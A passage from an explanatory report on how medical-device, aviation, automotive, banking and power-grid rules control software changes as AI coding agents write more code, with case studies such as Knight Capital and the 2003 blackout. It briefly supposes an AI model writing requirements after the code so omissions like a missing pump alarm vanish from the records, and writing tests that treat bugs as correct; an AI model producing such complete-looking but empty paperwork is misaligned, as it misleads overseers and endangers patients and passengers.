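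A coding agent could repeat this mistake by copying a routine from an old device into a new one. The routine might meet its written requirements and pass its old tests, but only someone who knew the old device could say which dangers its hardware had prevented. Timing faults also remain hard to find. A UK air traffic control failure in September 2026 depended on the exact millisecond when a second request arrived, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK air traffic control outage caused by ‘software defect’* (2026).

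### When a device needs a new submission

In the United States, many medical devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains when a later change needs another submission. That depends on what the change could do to the device, so the same test applies whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

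According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the 2016 draft of this guidance meant that a new 510(k) was likely to be necessary if a change could cause or alter a hazardous situation, required a new safeguard or affected how the device worked clinically. Under the draft, the manufacturer usually didn't need one if the change only strengthened security or returned the device to its cleared specification. RegDesk, a consultancy, confirms that the final version requires a new submission for a change that affects clinical performance.

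The maker of an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein, can probably replace flawed encryption code without a new submission to the FDA. The same is probably true of repairing an alarm that an earlier update broke. But the maker will probably need FDA clearance before it changes how the pump calculates a dose from the patient's weight.

The manufacturer decides for itself whether a change is exempt and records its reasons. A change to a pump's encryption, for example, is exempt only if it has no other effect on the pump. But the new code might use so much processor time that an alarm sounds two seconds late. Engineers who do not understand how the pump shares its processor could record the change as harmless in good faith.

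AI-found security flaws put more pressure on this step. Since 2023, US law has required makers of new connected devices to plan for patching critical flaws as soon as possible. The exemption for security changes speeds up those patches, which protects patients from attackers. It also means the FDA doesn't review most of these patches in advance, so the manufacturer's understanding of the device matters more.

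### AI inside a device

A pump can contain code that AI wrote without containing any AI. That code is a fixed set of instructions, just like code written by a person. A device that does contain AI, such as a program that looks for disease in X-ray images, uses a trained model while it treats or diagnoses patients. The rules for changing that model can be more flexible than the rules for changing the pump's code.

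The manufacturer of such a device can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan. According to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025), the plan lets the company make the planned changes without a new submission for each one. The company must describe the changes, how it will test them and what risks they carry. Changes outside the plan may still need a submission.

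For example, a plan might let a company retrain a program that detects collapsed lungs. Each new version would have to find at least 95% of cases in a fixed set of images and raise false alarms on no more than 8% of healthy ones. The company could release any version that passed. If the company wanted the program to detect pneumonia too, it would probably need a new submission.

The plan sets how the new model must perform in tests, which is useful because nobody can explain a trained model line by line. It doesn't give a company general permission to let coding agents rewrite its devices' software. The law firm King & Spalding notes that a separate FDA draft from 2024 applies the same idea to devices without AI. Such a plan could cover AI-written changes, but only those specific enough for the company to describe and test in advance.

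### Aircraft software

Aviation authorities in the US and Europe accept DO-178C, a standard published in 2011, as a way to show that aircraft software is safe. It has five levels based on the effect of a failure. Each level has a set of objectives that the developer must show have been met.

| Level | Effect of a failure | Objectives | What tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect the result by itself |
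| B | Hazardous, possibly with a few deaths | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major, possibly with injuries | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set measure |
| E | None | 0 | Nothing |

Traceability is central to the standard. Developers break each requirement for the aircraft system into detailed software requirements, link those to the code and the tests, and must be able to follow the links backwards. If any code has no requirement behind it, they must add the missing requirement, justify the code or remove it. They base tests on the requirements, which helps prevent the problem described earlier, where AI models wrote tests that treated a bug as correct behaviour.

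DO-178C also covers software tools. If a tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output, the developer must qualify it, which means showing that it is reliable enough for its purpose. The strictest qualification applies to tools that could put an error into the aircraft's software. Qualifying a large AI model would be very difficult because the developer would have to specify what the model should do and show that it does it.

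It is much easier for an engineer to write code with an unqualified AI tool, which is allowed if people check all of its output. The rule is sensible, because a bad line of code is equally dangerous whoever wrote it. But it relies entirely on the human check, and evidence from other software companies suggests that this check weakens as the amount of code grows. At the higher levels of DO-178C, someone other than the developer must do much of the checking. The standard allows a tool to take that person's place, but the tool would then need qualification.

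### Testing "A and (B or C)"

Level A requires the strictest form of test coverage, modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result while the other conditions stay the same.

Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift after landing. Under a simplified rule, they should deploy if the aircraft is on the ground (A) and the pilot has either armed them (B) or selected reverse thrust (C), which can be written as "A and (B or C)".

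| Test | On the ground (A) | Armed (B) | Reverse thrust (C) | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Deploy |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | Stay closed |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | Stay closed |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Deploy |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, tests 1 and 3 only in B, and tests 3 and 4 only in C. The result changes each time, so all three conditions matter. Testing every combination would take eight tests. According to LDRA, a company that sells testing tools, n conditions need at least n + 1 tests instead of 2ⁿ. For ten conditions, that is at least 11 tests instead of 1,024.

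But these four tests can miss a serious bug. Suppose the programmer forgets the brackets and writes "A and B or C". Most programming languages interpret this as "(A and B) or C". All four tests would still pass and meet the coverage requirement for the faulty code, even though the spoilers would now deploy in flight whenever the pilot selected reverse thrust.

The team could have caught this with the same number of tests. If test 2 had used an aircraft in the air with the spoilers not armed and reverse thrust selected, the faulty code would have deployed the spoilers and failed the test. Both sets of tests give full coverage. An engineer who knows that spoilers must never deploy in flight has a reason to choose the better set, while a person or AI model trying only to reach 100% coverage does not.

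The cost of this testing has also slowed changes to aircraft software. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst and Veerhusen) describes an industry survey in which many developers called the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant. AI could make such tests much cheaper to write. That would free engineers to think about dangerous cases, but it would also let a company produce complete coverage reports for code that its engineers barely know.

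### The Airbus A320 recall

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark suddenly pitched down at 35,000 feet. It lost about 100 feet, and 22 people had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. A month later, Airbus told airlines to replace the latest version of the aircraft's elevator aileron computer, which moves control surfaces on the tail and wings. The National (2025) reported that about 6,000 jets were affected, more than half of the global A320 fleet.

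The official explanation is less settled than many headlines suggested. Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation "may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls". Its alert to airlines, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, described a vulnerability in the computer when it ran software version L104. But the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) doesn't mention radiation or solar flares, and describes a malfunction of the computer as a "possible contributing factor".

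The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads the investigation. Its preliminary findings, reproduced by NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website, also cite a concern with the computer's software design as a possible contributing factor. French investigators at BEA reported in their first notice, *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, that the event probably happened as control switched between computers. Passengers suing JetBlue, Airbus and the computer's maker, Thales, have used that notice to question the radiation explanation, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Both explanations could be true if corrupted data caused the switch or interfered with it.

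A software update could make a computer vulnerable to radiation. In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (2026), Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, explains that a single particle can flip a bit in memory from 0 to 1. Designers normally protect against this by having several channels repeat a calculation and outvote a wrong answer, and software can add protection by keeping three copies of important data. Daniels suspects that L104 added a function that the other channels did not check and that lacked enough protection of its own, but he says this is a guess.

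The evidence that version L104 was the problem is stronger than the evidence about what triggered it. EASA required airlines to remove L104 before the next flight and allowed them to return to an earlier version, L103+. This was fairly quick on about two thirds of the affected jets. Some older aircraft needed new hardware, ch-aviation reported. None of the official accounts mentions AI, but the case shows that a defect can get through strict certification.

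Fixing a software fault without going back to an older version can take years. A routine cockpit update on the Boeing 737 MAX introduced a flaw that could disengage automated navigation after an aborted landing. One customer reported it in November 2024, but Boeing had planned the permanent fix for 2028, according to The Brussels Times' *Boeing experiences software issues with 737 Max planes*. Boeing is now trying to finish sooner. Asianet Newsable's *Boeing 737 MAX Software Glitch Does Not Pose In-Flight Safety Issue* reports that the US aviation regulator found no unsafe condition, which may explain the lack of urgency. Several large airlines still asked for the earlier software. It is unclear how much of the planned delay was due to certification.

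### Cars

Carmakers use ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems. They rate each possible failure by how badly it could hurt people (1 to 3), how often the car is in a situation where it would matter (1 to 4) and how hard it would be for the driver to stay in control (1 to 3). Together these determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. Adding up the three numbers gives the same result as the table in the standard:

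| Total | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | ASIL D, the strictest |
| 9 | ASIL C |
| 8 | ASIL B |
| 7 | ASIL A |
| 6 or less | Ordinary quality management |

If a car brakes hard by itself on a motorway, it could kill people (3), cars often drive on motorways (4) and the driver can do little about it (3). The scores add up to 10, so the braking software falls under ASIL D. If almost any driver could easily override the brakes, the score for what the driver can do would be 1 and the software would need only ASIL B.

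Before changing safety-related software, the carmaker must analyse what else the change could affect and decide which tests to repeat. For ASIL D, someone independent of the team that developed the system must assess its safety. ISO 26262 also has rules for tools, similar to the rules in aviation. A carmaker needs less evidence about a tool if later checks would probably catch its mistakes.

UN Regulation 156 covers software updates and has applied to all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024. To get approval for a type of car, the manufacturer needs an audited system for managing updates. The manufacturer must record which software each vehicle has, protect updates from tampering, and check whether an update affects anything that the authorities approved. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. The manufacturer must also ensure that a failed over-the-air update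 leaves the car running its previous software or in another safe state.

This protects well against a broken or malicious installation, but less well against an update that installs correctly and contains a latent defect. The regulation sets no limit on how often manufacturers can update cars and does not require a staged rollout, so a manufacturer could legally send the same defect to its whole fleet overnight. The United States does not apply the regulation. Carmakers there certify their own vehicles, and the safety regulator mostly acts afterwards, through investigations and recalls.

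### Can AI-written paperwork satisfy the rules?

These rules slow AI-driven change in the most dangerous systems. A coding agent can write a new braking function in minutes, but engineers still need time to test it in a real car, and an independent assessor has to examine the evidence. Faster coding may therefore save little time overall. The rules have less effect on software in the lower classes, where fewer checks apply.

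The cost of these checks may also encourage companies to put more changes into each release. Suppose every release needs 2,000 hours of testing, plus 40 hours for each change. With ten changes, testing takes 240 hours per change, but with 50 it takes 80. A company whose agents produce changes quickly would save money by waiting until it had 50. By Lehman's reasoning, each release would then be much harder to understand, with 1,225 possible pairs of changes instead of 45.

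Developers could also meet many of the requirements with documents that nobody understands. An AI model could write the software's requirements, the code, the tests and the links between them in an afternoon. It could also write the software's requirements last, by describing what the code already does. If it had forgotten to code a pump's low-battery alarm, it would then leave the alarm out of the requirements too, and the records would still look complete.

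Paperwork had this weakness before AI. Qt Group surveyed 100 leaders in safety-critical industries for *The State of Software Quality in Safety-Critical Industries* and found that almost half of their teams waited until the release stage to examine a program's structure. The company warns that design documents drift further from the code over time. It sells tools that address this problem, but its warning is consistent with Naur's older observation that documentation cannot replace people who know the program.

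Good auditors can make it harder to get empty paperwork accepted. In aviation, they often choose a requirement and follow it through the design, code and tests. They could also ask an engineer to explain the code and predict its behaviour, but would probably have time to do this only for a sample of the most dangerous functions.

### Liability for defective software

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive gives companies another reason to understand the software they sell. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for defects the software causes.

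An injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Harm can include injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data. A manufacturer cannot avoid liability by showing that an AI tool wrote the faulty line.

The directive also changes liability after a sale. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect it introduces through an update, or for failing to supply an update needed to keep the product safe. An operator or repair company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer. Older products generally stay under the previous rules unless someone substantially modifies them after the new rules take effect.

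Courts can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. They can also presume a defect, or its link to the harm, if the claim is likely to be true but the product is so complex that the injured person would have excessive difficulty proving it. The company can try to rebut a presumption, but it would need experts who can explain what the software did. Even extensive AI-written records may be of little help if no one at the company can answer questions about them.

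The directive compensates people only after they have been hurt, and it does not cover purely financial losses, so it would do little for a passenger whose flight was cancelled. Companies tend to insure themselves against such claims, and the directive could reduce the oversight gap before anyone is injured if insurers charge more when a manufacturer cannot show that its engineers understand the code. But if insurers look only at certificates, the directive will give companies another reason to collect them.

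## How do banks and power grids control software changes?

Banks and grid operators mostly approve their own software changes. Regulators require each company to have a procedure for testing and approving changes, and later check whether staff followed it. A maker of medical devices must sometimes wait for its regulator's clearance, but a bank can release a new payment function without it. Self-approval is practical because a company's engineers know its systems better than an inspector could, and no inspector could read every change. But it makes safety depend heavily on discipline inside the company, because inspectors mostly see records of approvals.

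### AI coding tools and old COBOL systems

Large banks use AI coding tools but have not publicly disclosed how much of the code they run was written by AI. JPMorgan Chase said in 2025 that a coding assistant had made its engineers 10% to 20% more productive, and Goldman Sachs began a trial of the coding agent Devin that year. Such announcements do not separate code that moves customers' money from code for websites, reports or internal tools.

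Some of the riskiest work involves COBOL, a programming language from 1959 that many banks still use for accounts and payments. The people who wrote these programs have often retired, so the programs were already hard to oversee before AI arrived. Morgan Stanley built a tool that turns old code into plain-English descriptions, which its developers use to write new programs. The bank said in 2025 that the tool had processed nine million lines of code and saved 280,000 hours. Its developers still have to think through the new program, so they learn more about it than they would if an agent translated the old code directly.

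A translation can look right and still change what customers pay. Suppose an old program calculates monthly interest with this line:

```cobol
COMPUTE INTEREST = BALANCE * RATE.
```

The interest field has two decimal places. On a balance of $1,234.56 at 0.375% a month, the exact interest is $4.6296. COBOL drops the extra digits unless the programmer adds the word "ROUNDED", so the customer receives $4.62. An AI agent that writes the same formula in a modern language might round to the nearest cent and pay $4.63. With ten million accounts, about half would gain a cent each month, so the bank would pay about $50,000 more a month and its books would no longer match other systems.

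The old program may also have been wrong and the new one right. That depends on what the bank promised its customers, which the line of code doesn't show. Naur would have expected this problem, since the reason for the missing word was part of the original programmers' theory of the program.

Banks can catch many such mistakes with a parallel run, in which the old and new programs process the same transactions and engineers compare the results. This would expose the rounding error on the first day. But a parallel run from February to April doesn't test the year-end calculations. The bank can test those by replaying last December's data, if it has kept them, though a rule that last applied during the 2008 banking crisis may still go untested.

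Leaving the old code alone is risky too. Today Headline's *Increasing reliance on complex technology leaves banks vulnerable* cites UK parliamentary committee figures for January 2023 to February 2025, when Barclays had 33 system failures and HSBC and Santander had 32 each. The counts do not show how many of these failures began in old code, but Justin Kuruvilla of Risk Ledger, a supply-chain security company, linked recent errors at Barclays and Citigroup to legacy systems. A careful translation could improve oversight if the bank's engineers study the result, but a quick one could replace one program that nobody understands with another.

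### Knight Capital

Old code caused one of the costliest software failures in finance. On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, an American broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million after an incomplete update. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the country's stock markets, described the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

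Knight's order-routing program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005, engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. For the next seven years, the function would have kept sending orders if anything had switched it on.

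In July 2012, Knight prepared for a new trading program at the New York Stock Exchange. To switch on the new function, its engineers reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. They meant to delete Power Peg in the same update. Starting on July 27, they installed the update on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check it.

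When the exchange's program opened on August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag triggered Power Peg. Knight was processing only 212 customer orders, but the server sent millions. In about 45 minutes, these produced four million trades in 397 million shares, and Knight lost more than $10 million a minute.

Knight's staff had a chance to prevent the loss. From 8:01 a.m., almost an hour and a half before the market opened, a Knight system sent them 97 emails that mentioned an error called "Power Peg disabled". The system's designers had not meant these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. After the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the firm's limits and was not connected to the controls that could have stopped the orders.

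The engineers made matters worse when they tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. Undoing a change this way is normally safe and requires little understanding, but only when nothing else has changed along with it. In this case, incoming orders still carried the flag and those servers still contained Power Peg, so they began sending unwanted orders too.

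The gradual installation gave little protection either. The exchange's program did not open until August 1, so the servers probably received no orders before then that would have triggered the fault. As with Microsoft's gateway, the trial period did not include the conditions that caused the failure.

The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the server that had been missed and prevented the failure. It also found weaknesses in Knight's internal review, in which the compliance department had listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked but had not considered what would happen if the order router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when one trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. The firm tightened controls on that desk's system but did not look for similar weaknesses elsewhere.

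Knight agreed to pay a $12 million fine (SEC, 2013), less than 3% of what it had already lost. The risk of such a loss should have been a stronger reason for care than the fine, but the firm had not prepared for it.

AI had nothing to do with the failure, and a short automated check comparing the eight servers would have caught it. But builders of coding agents told Lyu and colleagues that agents often add a new version of a function without removing the old one. Each leftover function could cause a failure like Power Peg's if someone later reuses a setting or name that switches it on.

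### Rules for banks and exchanges

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers, trading venues and other financial firms since January 2025. Firms must record, test, assess, approve and verify every change to their computer systems. Detailed rules under the act require the people who approve a change to be independent of those who request it or carry it out. Firms also need a plan for abandoning a change that goes wrong. Verifying the change would probably have revealed the server that Knight failed to update.

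In an emergency, DORA lets a bank install a patch under a faster procedure, as long as it has safeguards and then documents, reassesses and approves the change afterwards. This is sensible for occasional emergencies, but during a surge of patches like the one in late 2026, a bank could end up with many live changes that it has not yet properly assessed.

The detailed rules also require source-code reviews that include static analysis and tests that run the code. A bank could automate much of this work, and the rules don't specify how thoroughly a person must read and understand the code.

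The United States has no single law like DORA for its banks. Examiners from the OCC (the regulator of national banks), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) inspect banks and judge whether their controls are good enough. The agencies' joint examination handbook gives examiners guidance on sound change management but sets no binding rules. Banks must report a serious computer incident to their regulator within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred.

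The same supervision covers AI. Mondaq's *Policing Bot Bankers* notes that US regulators often say there is "no AI exception" to the laws they enforce, so a bank cannot excuse a harmful change by blaming an AI tool. Banks are also responsible for managing risks from their suppliers. Mondaq's *Dangers Of Interconnectedness* describes joint guidance from 2023 covering every stage of a bank's relationship with a supplier.

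Supervisors can react quickly once something fails. After JPMorgan's outage in November 2026, the Treasury and the OCC called banks within minutes of the report to check that the problem was contained and not a cyberattack, according to a person quoted by Khaleej Times. No rule had required either of them to approve the bank's update beforehand.

Stock exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading systems follow the SEC's Regulation SCI, adopted in 2014. They need written procedures for developing and testing software, must review their systems every year and must tell the SEC promptly about significant failures. They also report major system changes to the SEC every quarter. The SEC first proposed requiring 30 days' notice before each major change but dropped the idea, so it learns about many changes only after they are live.

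Regulation SCI does not cover an ordinary broker's order router, such as the one that failed at Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending the regulation to the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Brokers must still follow the market access rule that Knight broke, which requires controls to stop mistaken orders.

| Rules | Who follows them | Main duty before a change | What the regulator hears |
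|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | EU financial firms | Test it and have an independent person approve it | Major incidents |
| US bank supervision | US banks | Follow controls that examiners accept | Serious incidents within 36 hours |
| Regulation SCI | Exchanges, clearing houses and some trading systems | Follow written development and testing procedures | Failures, and major changes every quarter |

### Three kinds of grid software

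Utilities manage software differently depending on how much harm an error could cause. An error in billing software can result in a wrong bill, while an error in the software that protects a power line can cut off power to a town.

| Software | What it does | How changes usually reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Control room | Shows operators the state of the grid, raises alarms and sends commands | The vendor supplies an update, and the utility tests and installs it |
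| Substation devices | Detect faults and open circuit breakers within a fraction of a second | Engineers load new software from the manufacturer, sometimes on site |
| Office systems | Handle email, billing and planning | Updates often arrive automatically |

Control rooms and substations use operational technology, such as the protective relays that open circuit breakers when they detect a fault. A relay's manufacturer rarely gives the utility the source code. The utility's engineers can test how the relay responds to simulated faults, but they usually cannot find out whether a person or an AI wrote its software. As with banks, nobody has published figures on the share of the grid's code written by AI.

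### The alarm that failed in 2003

On August 14, 2003, a software fault in an Ohio control room helped cause the largest blackout in North American history. At 2:14 p.m., the alarm program at the utility FirstEnergy stopped working. Nothing warned the operators that it had failed, so they took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was healthy.

Investigators initially established only that the program had stalled while processing an alarm. General Electric, which supplied the software, later traced the stall to a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which two tasks run. Two parts of the program wrote to the same data at once and corrupted it, and the alarm program went into an endless loop. Programmers use locks, like the one in Microsoft's gateway, to prevent such collisions.

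General Electric said the software had run for more than three million hours in total without this fault appearing. By the rule given earlier, that supports a failure rate of no more than about one per million hours. Even at that rate, 100 control rooms using the software around the clock would together have almost one such failure a year.

The backup server did not help because it ran the same stalled alarm program. When the main server failed at 2:41 p.m., its work moved automatically to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 and saw that all the expected programs were running, so they thought they had fixed the problem. They did not ask the control room whether the alarms worked, and learned only at 3:42 that the alarms were still frozen.

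By then, three major power lines had failed. Each had touched an overgrown tree while carrying less power than its limit. The Register (2004) reported that operators trusted their screens so much that they discounted phone calls about the worsening conditions. At 4:06, the loss of a fourth line started a cascade of failures. Within seven minutes, more than 500 generating units had shut down and tens of millions of people had lost power.

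The bug was only part of the cause. The US-Canada task force that investigated the blackout found that FirstEnergy could have prevented it by disconnecting part of the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability rules for the grid, rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and blames the decisions of people and organisations. This is fair, since FirstEnergy could have cut the trees and set up an alarm to warn operators when the alarm program failed. But the bug took away the operators' best chance to notice the problem in time.

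FirstEnergy's software dated from 1995, had last received a major update in 1998 and was not running the latest version. The company had already decided to replace it. The alarms had failed before, although not in this way. A utility can therefore have a large oversight gap even if it rarely changes its code.

### Patches, tests and suppliers

The task force's top recommendation was to replace the grid's voluntary rules with mandatory ones. Congress passed the necessary law in 2005. NERC now writes and enforces the standards under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards cover computer security, and three of them govern software changes.

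CIP-007 requires a utility to check at least every 35 days whether new security patches apply to its systems. The utility then has another 35 days to install each applicable patch or write a dated plan for reducing the risk another way, such as closing a network connection. The utility chooses the plan's completion date, so the rule sets no fixed limit on how long a system can stay unpatched.

Under CIP-010, the utility must keep a record of the software on each system and authorise and document any change to it. At the most important control centres, staff must also test a change before they install it, normally on a copy of the system. The test must show that the change has not weakened security controls, such as passwords or closed network ports. It does not have to show that the alarms still work, although a careful utility would test them too. A separate NERC standard now requires control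 rooms to have a monitor that warns operators if the alarm software fails.

CIP-013 requires utilities to have a plan for managing the risks of what they buy from suppliers. The plan must cover how vendors report security flaws and how the utility checks that software is genuine. This check shows that an update came from the vendor and that nobody altered it on the way, so it would not catch a bug written by the vendor's coding agent.

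| Duty | Standard | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether new patches apply | CIP-007 | At least every 35 days |
| Install a patch or write a plan to reduce the risk | CIP-007 | Within 35 days of the check |
| Test a change at the most important control centres | CIP-010 | Before installing it |
| Update the record of installed software | CIP-010 | Within 30 days of the change |
| Review the plan for suppliers | CIP-013 | At least every 15 months |

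These three standards apply to the parts of the grid whose failure would do the most harm. Smaller sites follow a simpler standard, CIP-003, which has no comparable deadlines for patches. In March 2026, FERC approved a stricter version of CIP-003 to reduce the risk of break-ins (Federal Register, 2026). Small utilities may struggle to do more. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes a senior US energy official as saying that some rural utilities serving military bases "have one person working on IT".

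FERC also approved new versions of all three standards that month. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) adapts them to virtual machines, which are software copies of physical computers. Engineers can create, move and delete them quickly, so a fixed record of what is installed on each server doesn't describe such a system well. In *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects the changes to CIP-007 and CIP-010 to affect utilities' daily work the most.

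The new standards also give utilities more freedom to make exceptions. At present, a utility must apply for an exception if its equipment cannot meet certain requirements. Under the new wording, it can decide for itself that the equipment is incapable and choose another safeguard. FERC worried that this would remove meaningful oversight, so it ordered NERC to define when utilities may use the exception and to make them report it. FERC did not require anyone to approve the exception in advance.

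Utilities have until 2028 to comply with the CIP virtualization standards. The standards take effect at the start of the first calendar quarter that begins at least 24 months after May 26, 2026. That would be July 1, 2028, though Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the date as April 1. Utilities can adopt the standards earlier.

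Audits suggest that most utilities follow the existing rules. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) states that most of the procedures FERC examined met the requirements, with some gaps. GRC Report's *Federal Review Finds Strengths & Weak Spots in Utility Cybersecurity Programs* adds that FERC wants evidence of what staff do in practice as well as written policies. Auditors who ask for this evidence are more likely to notice when staff don't follow a written procedure.

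### Are 35 days too long?

Attackers can now move much faster than these deadlines. *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article Siemens Energy contributed to POWER Magazine, puts the time AI needs to exploit a flaw at 15 minutes. Siemens Energy makes equipment for the power industry and has an interest in selling faster protection, and 15 minutes is unlikely to be typical of well-defended equipment. But even if an attack took a full day to prepare, the attacker would be ready long before the utility's deadline.

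If a vendor releases a patch just after a utility's monthly check, the utility may not look at it for 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install the patch or write a plan, for a total of 70 days. If patches come out at random times, the average wait for the next check is 17.5 days, so a utility that always uses its full allowance would take about 52 days on average.

The comparison makes the grid look more exposed than it is. An attacker who knows about a flaw in a relay still has to reach it, and other CIP rules require utilities to separate control systems from outside networks. Patching a relay is also risky, because a faulty update could open a circuit breaker or stop it from opening when it should. Where attackers cannot easily reach a device, testing first is usually the better choice, as in the earlier example of the bank. Utilities may also patch much sooner than the rules require.

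The danger is greater for systems that connect to office networks or to vendors. Once inside, the fastest AI-assisted attackers can steal data within 25 minutes, according to a security company quoted in POWER Magazine's *Project Glasswing*. The article describes a group of technology companies that uses Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws before attackers do. One flaw had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is an operating system often used in firewalls, which are meant to separate control systems from other networks.

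More discoveries also make the deadlines harder to meet. Suppose a utility has one engineer, who needs two hours to assess each patch. The engineer has about 200 working hours in 35 days, and 40 patches take 80 of them. If the number of patches rises fourfold, the work takes 320 hours and the engineer cannot finish in time. The utility can hire someone, spend less time on each patch or rely on AI to sort them. Shorter deadlines would make this worse unless utilities also had more staff or fewer patches.

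### The Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union is also putting more responsibility on the companies that sell software and equipment. Its Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with digital parts, including much of the software and networked equipment that banks and utilities buy. It leaves out products that already have their own security rules, such as medical devices and cars. The act takes effect in stages:

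- It entered into force on December 10, 2024.
- Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in one of their products.
- From December 11, 2027, new products must meet the act's main security requirements.

Manufacturers will then have to provide free security updates throughout a product's support period, which must normally be at least five years. NIST puts the life of much operational equipment at 10 to 15 years, so a utility could run devices for many years after the patches stop.

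The act also requires manufacturers to release security patches separately from new features where technically possible. That should make changes smaller, and so easier for an operator to test and reverse. The same requirements apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code. Makers of most ordinary products can assess their own compliance.

### What regulators ask about AI

Regulators' questions in 2026 have focused more on AI agents and tools than on AI-written code. The OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC have been asking banks what limits they place on agents, who approves the agents' actions and how staff can shut them down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). They also ask whether banks can trace an agent's decisions afterwards. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank are pressing banks to improve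 their plans for recovering from a serious disruption. The article relies on unnamed sources, and the three US agencies declined to comment.

The questions about limits and approval would be just as useful for coding agents. Broad permissions and the lack of a second approval were the weak points in Amazon's Kiro incident. A bank that can answer its regulator's questions about an agent that fights cyberattacks could apply the same controls to one that changes payment software.

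In the power industry, FERC's audits have begun to cover AI tools. Ampyx Cyber, a consultancy that advises utilities on NERC's CIP rules, reports in *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026) that the 2026 audits raised the question of which protected systems and information these tools can reach. Its *AI Change Control and NERC CIP* (2026) argues that a utility may need to repeat its access review after an AI tool gains new abilities.

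Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* (2026) points out that a vendor can update the model behind an AI tool without altering anything in the utility's CIP-010 record, so the utility might not notice the change. Suppose a utility uses an online AI tool to decide which patches are urgent. The vendor replaces the model overnight, and the new one starts to rank a certain kind of flaw as harmless. The utility's procedure for approving changes never starts, because no software on its own computers has changed.

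Regulators could use change records to find out how much AI-written code these sectors run, without having to read the code. Banks under DORA already have to record every change, and utilities keep records under CIP-010. Each record could also state whether AI wrote the code, if the company knows, and name someone who can explain it. Vendors would have to supply the answer for much of the grid's software, and some developers would conceal their use of AI, as Black Duck's survey found. Even with incomplete records, an auditor would know whom to question about some changes.

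## Can machines check code that people no longer read?

Machines can check much of the code that people no longer read, but only against requirements that somebody has stated. Formal verification gives the strongest assurance because a proof covers every input. But if the specification leaves something out, a program can be proved correct and still do the wrong thing. AI review and automated testing take less work, and each misses different kinds of bugs.

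### AI code review

An AI reviewer reads a proposed change, often along with other parts of the program, and comments on possible faults. It can compare the code with a description in ordinary English, so it could in principle notice that a retry might send the same payment twice.

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) measured how often AI reviewers find real faults. They took faults that developers had already repaired, traced each one to the pull request that introduced it, and gave that pull request to nine AI systems. The best two found about a third of the 174 faults and nearly half of the most severe ones. Google's commercial product, Gemini Code Assist, found 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A team may therefore find its AI reviewer helpful without knowing how many faults it misses.

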